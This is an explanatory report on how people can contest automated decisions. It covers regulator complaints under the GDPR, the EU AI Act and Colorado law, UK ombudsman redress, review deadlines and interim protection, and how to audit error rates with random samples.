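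New EU rules should make such cases faster. The first authority will have six weeks to pass on a complaint that involves more than one country. The lead authority will then have six weeks to accept the case and 15 months to produce a draft decision, or 27 months if the case is complex, according to the text adopted by the Council of the EU. Karim could wait about a year and a half for a draft, or two and a half years in a complex case. An authority that misses a deadline can still issue a valid decision, but a court must take the delay into account if Karim sues it for not handling his complaint. The rules will cover complaints made after April 2, 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*.

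The same rules let an authority close some complaints early if it has evidence that the violation has ended. The person who complained then has four weeks to object. Closing a complaint early could get someone a quick answer, but a company could also get rid of awkward complaints by satisfying each person who makes one. The authority can still investigate the wider practice afterward, and it has good reason to do so if the same company keeps settling complaints.

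### When to refer a dispute, and what to send

A regulator can't investigate every wrong decision, so an operator or independent body needs to know which disputes to refer.

| Trigger | Example | Evidence to send |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected unlawful automation | Tomasz's delivery app can't name anyone who checked his photo before suspending him | The notice, the exact time of the suspension and the company's answers |
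| Discrimination across cases | A lender refuses older applicants twice as often as younger ones with similar finances | Results by age, and the method of comparison |
| Withheld evidence | A platform sends an outside reviewer nothing about Nadia's account | Each request and its date |
| Ignored rulings | An agency loses at a tribunal and keeps using the same method on other people | The ruling and the later decisions |
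| A rule the operator won't change | Ruth's agency keeps treating bookings as proof of travel after dozens of reversals | The number of reversals and the agency's written refusal |

A single suspension can be enough for the first trigger, because it can reveal that nobody reviews any suspensions. Proving discrimination usually takes figures from many cases, which the person complaining rarely has. She should be able to refer her suspicion to the regulator and let it demand the figures. The last trigger applies only if the rule may break the law, and Leila's thirteen-week limit, though harsh, is probably lawful.

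The affected person, or a charity acting for her, can refer a dispute to a regulator. An independent body that repeatedly sees the same fault should be able to refer it without asking the operator. Operators can also report themselves, and under the GDPR an authority considers cooperation when it sets a fine. Few operators will be keen to do this, and the people responsible for the disputed rule shouldn't decide whether to refer it. The operator's final letter should therefore name the right regulator and explain how to complain.

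The new EU rules require very little in a cross-border complaint: the person's name and contact details, information that helps to identify the company, and a description of the alleged violation. A charity also has to prove its status and, if it acts on someone's instructions, that it has them. The person needn't contact the company first unless her complaint concerns a right that starts with a request, such as seeing her data. But a busy regulator is more likely to act on a fuller file, which could contain:

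- a one-page summary with dates
- the decision, the person's objections and the operator's replies
- any data that she obtained from the operator
- an estimate of how many other people are affected, and its basis
- the records that the regulator should demand, such as a log of who opened her case
- the state of her own dispute, including any urgent deadline

The sender should remove other people's names unless the regulator asks for them.

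### What a complaint entitles a person to

| | GDPR | EU AI Act, Article 85 | Colorado's Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | The person whose data the operator used, or a non-profit acting for her | Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act | Anyone can write to the Attorney General, but the Act sets up no complaint process |
| What the authority must do | Investigate as far as appropriate and report the outcome | Take the complaint into account in its supervision of the market | Nothing for the individual |
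| Can she challenge the authority in court? | Yes, including if it doesn't handle her complaint | Only if other laws allow it | Not under the Act |
| Can she sue the operator? | Yes, including for compensation | Only under other laws | Only under other laws |

The GDPR gives the affected person the most protection, and it requires the regulator to investigate a complaint to an appropriate extent. Britain's version is similar, and the ICO's *Data protection framework* describes the same duty. This wording allows the regulator to do very little in a minor case.

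Article 85 of the AI Act lets people complain about a system even if its decisions didn't affect them. A researcher who finds that a hiring system ranks older applicants lower can complain without having applied for a job. The complaint goes to a market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems much as it might supervise unsafe products. The authority has to consider her findings, but the Act doesn't entitle her to a decision on her complaint. An applicant should therefore complain under the GDPR as well.

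The Colorado General Assembly left enforcement of the Act to the Attorney General, so Aisha can't sue a lender under it for refusing to review her application. She could still sue under another law, such as the state's anti-discrimination law.

Until 2030, the Attorney General must give an operator 60 days to fix a violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated or can't be fixed. An operator that breaks the Act unknowingly may therefore face no penalty if it fixes the violation after getting a notice. The Act also leaves open whether the operator must review Aisha's case or only fix the problem for future applicants, so she could still have no mortgage even if the regulator succeeds.

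### When an ombudsman finds a problem that affects thousands

In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service decides individual complaints about financial firms, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the firms. The ombudsman often sees a problem first because customers bring it their cases, but solving a large problem complaint by complaint would take years.

Disputes over car loans tested this arrangement. Lenders had paid dealers commission for arranging the loans, often without telling customers. In January 2024 the ombudsman published its first decisions in favour of customers over one type of commission. Lenders challenged those decisions in the High Court and lost. Other cases went to the Supreme Court, which ruled in August 2025 that one lender had acted unfairly by paying a high commission without disclosing it. In March 2026 the FCA published rules for an industry-wide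 compensation scheme, according to its *Wider Implications Framework Annual Report 2025/26*.

The ombudsman had about 90,000 related cases and has been sorting them so that it can move quickly once it is able to proceed. But opponents have challenged the scheme too, and a tribunal will probably hear the case in late 2026 or early 2027. Someone who complained in January 2024 may wait three years or more.

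These complaints were about commission, but a faulty lending model used by several banks could produce just as many. A common scheme can treat similar customers alike and reach people who never complained. Waiting for it also avoids having to redo thousands of decisions if the courts disagree. The argument for waiting is reasonable when customers want a refund on an old loan, but much weaker when a customer can't use her bank account, so the ombudsman should take urgent cases out of the queue.

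The two bodies are also changing how they work together. In March 2026 they settled the criteria for identifying a "mass redress event", a problem that may require compensation for many customers, and introduced a process for lead complaints, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA and FOS joint consultation and final policy* (2026). A bill now in Parliament would require the ombudsman to tell the FCA about issues with significant implications for the sector and to ask for its view when FCA rules are ambiguous, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising Redress Factsheet* (2026). The announcement *Financial Ombudsman Service reform to deliver fast and impartial complaint resolution* confirms that the ombudsman won't become part of the FCA.

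Operators elsewhere could copy the duty to pass on widespread problems. The bill would also tie the ombudsman's view of fairness more closely to the FCA's rules. Firms would find decisions easier to predict, and some in the industry already complain that the ombudsman acts like a second regulator. But a rule written before banks used a certain kind of model may not cover the harm that model causes, and an ombudsman with more freedom could still help the affected customer.

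Since October 2026 the ombudsman has also been able to dismiss complaints that would be better handled by a court or another dispute process, according to HSF Kramer's *Daily FSR update*. When it dismisses one for this reason, it should name the right body and offer to forward the file. Otherwise, a customer could go from the ombudsman to the ICO, be told that her complaint is about customer service, and end up back at the bank.

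### Which violations get attention

The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year of the state's Act, assuming the department would need 0.4 of an extra employee, or two days' work a week. That time has to cover lending, housing, jobs and several other areas, although the department can also use its existing staff.

Regulators have to choose their cases, and the law generally lets them. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a data protection authority that finds a violation doesn't always have to order a change or impose a fine. Choosing the cases that affect the most people makes sense, but it favours complainants who are well organised. The French drivers had a human rights organisation, a lawyer and a group that specialised in obtaining data, while Ruth has only a folder of clinic letters.

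Politics may also influence the choice. Sterling reports that in April a US State Department official called European fines the "biggest single source of friction" in economic relations with the EU. Large fines are often reduced or overturned after years of appeals, which may also discourage an authority from starting another expensive case.

Selective enforcement deters violations only if the penalty makes up for the low chance of getting caught. Suppose a company saves €1 million a year by leaving out human review and has a 2% chance each year of a fine. Obeying the law is cheaper only if the fine would exceed €50 million. For this kind of violation, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a fine above €50 million is possible only for a company with a turnover above €1.25 billion. For a company with the same savings but a turnover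 below €500 million, the limit is €20 million, so obeying the law is cheaper only if the yearly chance of a fine is above 5%.

A few very large fines may therefore influence companies like Uber, while smaller ones accept the risk of a fine. Regulators could reach the smaller ones with cheap, unannounced checks. For example, an authority could choose 50 operators at random each year and ask each for the full records of ten rejected disputes. It would then investigate any operator that couldn't show who reviewed them, even if nobody had complained.

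## Running the paths and checking the routing

An operator needs to record who had each dispute, for how long and with what evidence. It needs these records to run its review paths from day to day and to check whether it is sending disputes to the right ones. Without them, a regulator that asks about ten rejected disputes will learn little.

### Deadlines

Each path needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the operator misses it. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law gave the affected person nothing if the operator missed its 45-day limit for human review, but an operator can add such a rule itself.

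| Path | A workable deadline | What happens when it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated re-evaluation | One day | The dispute moves to a specialist without a new request |
| Specialist review | Two weeks if someone has lost an essential, otherwise 45 days | Interim protection starts if it hasn't already, and the person can go to an independent body |
| Policy review | 90 days to keep, change or pause the rule | A person checks every refusal under the disputed part of the rule until its owners decide |
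| Independent review | Five working days for the operator to send its file | The body can decide without the file, unless that could harm someone else |
| Regulator review | The operator can't set one | The person's own dispute continues, and a named employee checks on progress every three months |

The 45 days come from Colorado and the five working days from US health insurance. The other periods are suggestions.

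The 45-day deadline should run from the day the person's first letter arrives, even if the dispute moves to another team. Suppose Ruth Keller's letter goes to the policy team by mistake and stays there for 30 days before a specialist gets it. The specialist then has 15 days left. If the transfer restarted the count, the agency could take 75 days without missing a deadline. A specialist who receives a case on day 44 can't review it properly by day 45, so she should be able to take ten more days, as long as the agency tells the person why and counts the delay against the team that caused it.

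Deadlines can also make reviews worse. A reviewer with 20 files due on Friday can clear them fastest by confirming every decision. If she reverses 25% of the decisions she reviews well before the deadline but only 10% of those she finishes on the last day, someone should reread some of the last-day files. Granting every overdue dispute automatically would make the operator take the deadline seriously, but it would also give the reviewer another reason to rush. Automatic grants suit disputes over small sums, like Sam's $4 bicycle fee, but not disputes over mortgages.

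### Protecting people while they wait

Colorado's draft would have suspended an adverse outcome during review "where possible". An operator can make that more precise by matching the protection to the harm:

- If a wrong decision would cost someone a home, a basic income or medical treatment, it doesn't take effect until the review ends.
- If it stops someone from earning, as with Tomasz's courier account or Nadia's bakery page, a person decides within a day whether to restore the account, and refuses only because of a specific danger to others.
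- If it takes money that the operator could return later, the operator stops collecting it and charges no interest.
- If very little is at stake, the decision stands during the review.

Suspending a decision doesn't help someone who is asking for something she never had. If Aisha's bank suspends its refusal, she still has no mortgage. She needs an answer before the seller loses patience. A letting agency could hold a flat for a few days during a review.

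Protection works best when it starts before any harm occurs. The Colorado draft required a notice about cutting or ending an existing subsidy to give the date of the change. An operator could set that date at least two weeks ahead and automatically suspend the change if a dispute arrives before then.

Paying people during a review costs money because some of them will turn out not to be entitled to the payments. Suppose Ruth's agency pays 100 people $1,000 each while specialists review their cases, and 40 of them lose. If the agency recovers half of what it paid those 40, the protection costs $20,000, or about $333 for each of the 60 people who would otherwise have gone without money they were owed. Faster reviews would reduce the cost.

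### The record that moves with a dispute

In 126 of the 168 legal cases that Stewart collected, the main obstacle was lack of access to evidence. A transfer can create the same obstacle inside an operator if the second team gets only a category and a case number. Abiri argues that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model when the reasons for a decision depend on it. The record should contain:

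- the person's original letter and everything she sent with it
- the data the software used, as it stood on the day of the decision, with the source of each entry
- the software's version, output and reasons
- each earlier review, with the reviewer's name, the evidence she opened and her reasons
- any interim protection, and any date after which a decision would come too late

The source of each entry can settle a dispute. Under the Colorado draft, if an operator got personal data from someone else and had no documents to support it, the affected person's word that it was wrong would be enough. Dana, whom a letting agency rejected partly over a stranger's eviction, could then have that eviction removed without proving that she isn't the stranger.

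The draft also required operators to keep a record of each human review, including the reviewer's training, the times, the evidence available to her and a written justification. In her comment published by Contestability, Thornhill asked for records, made during the review, of what the reviewer actually considered. That is a stricter standard, because Ruth's clinic letters can be available to a reviewer who never reads them.

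The specialist makes a provisional decision before seeing the software's output and earlier decisions, so the record needs to keep these in a separate part that she opens later. The team that sends a dispute should stay responsible for it until the next team accepts it. Otherwise, a dispute can sit between two queues with nobody looking for it.

### Objecting to the path, and when to stop

Abiri also argues that the operator shouldn't have discretion over which disputes a reviewer can hear. An operator that sorts its own disputes can at least tell each person which path it has chosen, what the reviewer there can change and how to object to that choice. Someone who had no part in choosing the path should answer the objection within two working days, while the review continues. An objection shouldn't extend the deadline, because a person who expects to lose could otherwise object just to prolong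 her interim payments.

Some people will want another review after every refusal. TSPA notes that limiting appeals on online platforms leaves some wrong decisions in place, while unlimited appeals take up staff time on the same cases and make it more likely that a platform eventually restores something it shouldn't. One automated re-evaluation and one specialist review is a reasonable limit for most disputes. New evidence, a rule change or a serious mistake in the review, such as an unread letter, should reopen the case.

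The limit should apply to the dispute, not the person. The Digital Services Act lets platforms suspend users who frequently submit obviously unfounded complaints. According to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which compiles the platforms' own reports, YouTube suspended users this way about 1.5 million times in the second half of 2025. Many of those users were probably abusing the system, but someone who has made nine unfounded complaints may still have a valid tenth.

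The operator also needs a limit on repeating a decision that a review has overturned. TSPA warns that if moderators and appeal reviewers apply different standards, a platform may impose and lift the same penalty over and over. Once a specialist has found that Ruth never boarded her flight, next month's data match shouldn't stop her payments again because of the same booking.

### Why reversal rates mislead

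The rate at which each review path changes decisions depends on who complains and who reviews, as well as on how many decisions were wrong, so it isn't enough on its own to check the routing.

Suppose a platform requires a long form to appeal and gets 100 appeals, 40 of them about wrong decisions. It then replaces the form with a single button and gets 1,000 appeals, 100 of them about wrong decisions. If its reviewers make no mistakes, the reversal rate falls from 40% to 10%, although the platform corrects more than twice as many errors. TSPA notes that a very easy process attracts more appeals, including ones unlikely to succeed, and that people avoid complicated processes partly because they doubt anyone will listen. The reversal rate excludes people who give up, so an operator should also count how many start a form and abandon it.

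Generous reviewers also raise the reversal rate. If 200 of 1,000 disputed decisions are wrong, a reviewer who reverses 180 of those and 20 correct ones has a reversal rate of 20%. A colleague who reverses the same 180 and 220 correct ones has a rate of 40% but makes 200 more errors. The rate can also rise when nobody has made a mistake. TSPA says platforms can judge an appeal under the current policy, so a reviewer in May may reverse a decision that was right under the rules in March.

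Selection doesn't always undo gains in fairness. In Cook County, despite the extra appeals from owners of expensive homes, *Fairness Drift* found that the values behind the final tax bills kept the algorithm's improvement in fairness. The Cook County appeals file is incomplete, though, because it covers only appeals to the assessor, and owners can go straight to a separate Board of Review. Each year, about 4% of properties with no appeal to the assessor get a reduction from the Board. An operator that measures each path separately will miss appeals in the same way, so it should follow each decision across all the paths.

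### What 165 million complaints can't show

The figures of 165 million internal complaints and a 30% reversal rate come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). It presents the almost 50 million reversals as a success for users' rights, which they are in the sense that millions of people got back a post or an account they would otherwise have lost.

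People contest only a fraction of platforms' decisions, so the 30% reversal rate for complaints isn't an error rate for all decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million moderation decisions that eight large platforms sent to the EU's database in the second half of 2025. The platforms also reviewed their own decisions, and the Commission's announcement includes no independent check of a sample, so the figures don't show whether they were right to reject 115 million complaints or to grant the other 50 million. KPMG compared independent audits under the Act and found that duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions, with internal complaint handling among the worst.

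The total also combines very different services. For the second half of 2025, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives reversal rates of 9.6% for YouTube, 46.2% for TikTok and 93.5% for the online shop SHEIN. Together, the services that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. If YouTube had received twice as many complaints and every service's reversal rate had stayed the same, the combined rate would have dropped to about 35%, even if no service had changed how it reviewed complaints. The calculation excludes Google Search because it reported no outcomes for its 17.8 million complaints.

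Platforms also differ in how they count. Trujillo and colleagues report that some appeals never led to a decision, for example because the user withdrew, and that only Pinterest recorded partial reversals. LinkedIn's report lists about 4 million decisions that it took on its own initiative under its terms, but the EU database has only about 150,000 of them. With a gap that large, outsiders can't work out what share of LinkedIn's decisions people contest.

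The Commission adds that outside dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Their roughly 1,800 cases come only from the first half of 2025, while the internal complaints cover two years, so the ratio of one outside review to 90,000 internal complaints makes outside review look rarer than it was. In the second half of 2025, users submitted 14,989 outside disputes, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. Platforms lost 85.5% of the outside disputes that reached a decision, but users probably won many of these by default, as was the case for most user wins at Appeals Centre Europe.

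### Auditing a random sample

To measure errors, the operator has to choose the cases itself, at random. Suppose its software closed 20,000 disputes last year. The operator gives 400 of them to specialists who don't know whether the software granted or refused each one. The specialists reach a different result in 24 cases, or 6%, which suggests that the software got about 1,200 of the 20,000 wrong.

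A different 400 would have given a slightly different answer. If N is the total number of disputes, n is the number in the sample and p is the share that the specialists reverse, the usual 95% range is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1))

Here the range is 3.7% to 8.3%, or about 740 to 1,660 disputes. The last part of the formula has little effect unless the sample is a large share of the total, so 400 files give nearly the same precision for 200,000 disputes as for 20,000. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many files. At $60 each, the first 400 cost $24,000.

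This range allows only for chance in choosing the sample, not for specialists' mistakes, which may matter more. In the earlier cost example, specialists were wrong 6% of the time. If that were true here and the software had made no mistakes, the specialists would still have disagreed with it in about 24 of the 400 cases.

Someone therefore has to settle the disagreements. Two other specialists could read the 24 files together, without knowing which answer came from the software. Suppose they find that the software was wrong in 17. They should also read some of the 376 files on which the software and the first specialist agreed, since both can make the same mistake. If they read a quarter of these, 94 files, and find one error, there are probably about four among the 376. The new estimate is 21 errors in 400 files, or 5.25%, which means 1,050 wrong decisions. It is less biased than the first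 estimate but still rough, because the four errors are extrapolated from one.

**Small groups.** Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 disputes came by post, and the operator wants to know whether software handles them worse. A random sample of 400 disputes would include only about 20 of them. If specialists reverse two of those 20, the sample's reversal rate is 10%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to 32%. This range comes from an exact calculation because the formula above is unreliable for so few cases. To estimate a rate near 10% to within three percentage points, the operator would need to sample about 280 of the 1,000 postal disputes.

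It then has to correct for having picked so many postal disputes. If specialists reverse 28 of the 280 sampled postal disputes and 22 of the 400 others, pooling them gives 50 out of 680, or 7.4%. But only 1,000 of the 20,000 disputes are postal, so the estimate should be 10% of 1,000 plus 5.5% of 19,000, which is 1,145 errors, or 5.7%.

### Errors that nobody disputed

An operator can sample undisputed decisions in the same way, but the auditors have to look for evidence outside the file, such as boarding records, or contact people and ask what happened. When nobody complains, the file contains only what the operator already knew. If Ruth had never written to the agency, a specialist reading her file would find a flight booking and no return flight, and would probably confirm the decision. When auditors contact people, they should promise, as with reopened cases, that nobody will end up worse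 off, or people with something to lose won't answer.

Some people won't reply, and they may be the ones in most trouble. Suppose the operator writes to 500 people, 350 reply, and 21 of those 350 (6%) had a wrong decision. The operator then picks 50 of the 150 who didn't reply, and phones and visits them until it has reached them all. If six of the 50 had a wrong decision, about 18 of the 150 probably did too, which raises the estimate to 39 out of 500, or 7.8%.

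Random samples are good for estimating how many errors there are but slow at finding them. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests a method that ranks hiring decisions by the estimated size of the bias in each. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the harmed candidates, while reviewing a random 5% found 6%. Half of the harmed candidates were in the top 1%, so reviewing the next 4% added only about five percentage points. The remaining 45% were among decisions with lower bias estimates.

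An operator can use a ranking like this to find people to help, and a random sample to estimate how many it is still missing. It shouldn't report the share of errors in the top 5% as its overall error rate, since it chose those cases because they looked bad.

An easier way to get clues is what TSPA calls a disagreement report, which lets someone mark a decision as wrong without asking for a review. The people who use it still aren't a random sample, but they may include some who would never have appealed.

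### Signs of bad routing

| Sign | What to check | Change to the routing rule |
|---|---|---|
| A path never reverses anything | Whether its reviewers can change the result, and whether an audit finds errors | Send those disputes elsewhere until the reviewers have the authority and evidence they need |
| One group waits longer | Waiting times for the same kind of dispute, including cases still open | Reserve specialist time for the slower queue, or stop using the format of the evidence to choose the path |
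| Cases bounce between teams | Which grounds the bounced cases have in common | Give that combination to one specialist, who keeps the case until it closes |
| Outside bodies often reverse internal reviews | Whether they saw new evidence | If they did, ask for it before internal review; if not, let people skip internal review |
| People often win objections to the path | Which words or categories led to the wrong choice | Change the default path for that category |

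The first sign means more as the number of cases grows. If a path ought to reverse 5% of decisions, there is a 36% chance that it will reverse none of its first 20, so the operator can wait for more cases. The chance that it will reverse none of its first 200 is less than one in 25,000. If that happens, the operator should slip in some files with known errors and see how the reviewers handle them.

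Average waiting times leave out open cases, so it is better to compare the share of each group's disputes still open after 45 days. If that share is 10% for people who use the website and 30% for people who write letters, the operator has to find out where the letters are delayed. More specialist hours will help if the letters are waiting for a specialist, but not if the delay comes from the post room scanning letters only on Fridays.

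A dispute usually bounces between teams when it has two grounds and each team points to the one the other handles. Dana's letter could go back and forth for weeks, with the data team citing the retaliatory eviction and the policy team citing the stranger's eviction.

When an outside body reverses 40 of 50 internal reviews, the 40 reversals may have a common cause, though the 80% isn't the error rate of internal review. If 30 of them were due to a document that people first sent to the outside body, specialists should start asking for that document. If the outside body reached a different answer from the same file, the specialists may be misreading the evidence or deferring to the software. In that case, letting people skip internal review is fairer than making them wait for it, but it should be their choice, since internal review would still correct some decisions sooner.

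The operator should test a new routing rule before adopting it for everyone. For three months, it could send a random half of the affected disputes down the new path and the rest down the old one, as long as both paths follow the exclusion rules. It should then compare the errors that an audit finds, the time people waited and the number who gave up. If it compared reversal rates instead, the path with more generous reviewers could easily look better.

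Abiri proposes that operators publish a register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed. Outsiders can use such a register only if they know what its categories mean. Automattic's *Report Appeals*, for example, covers appeals about earlier reports. It sorts submissions into approved, rejected and invalid, and the invalid ones are mostly new reports or new appeals that don't concern an earlier report. If an operator approved 100 appeals, rejected 200 and called 100 invalid, the success rate for appeals would be 33% without the invalid ones and 25% with them. The register should give each category's count and definition, along with each audit's results and sample size.
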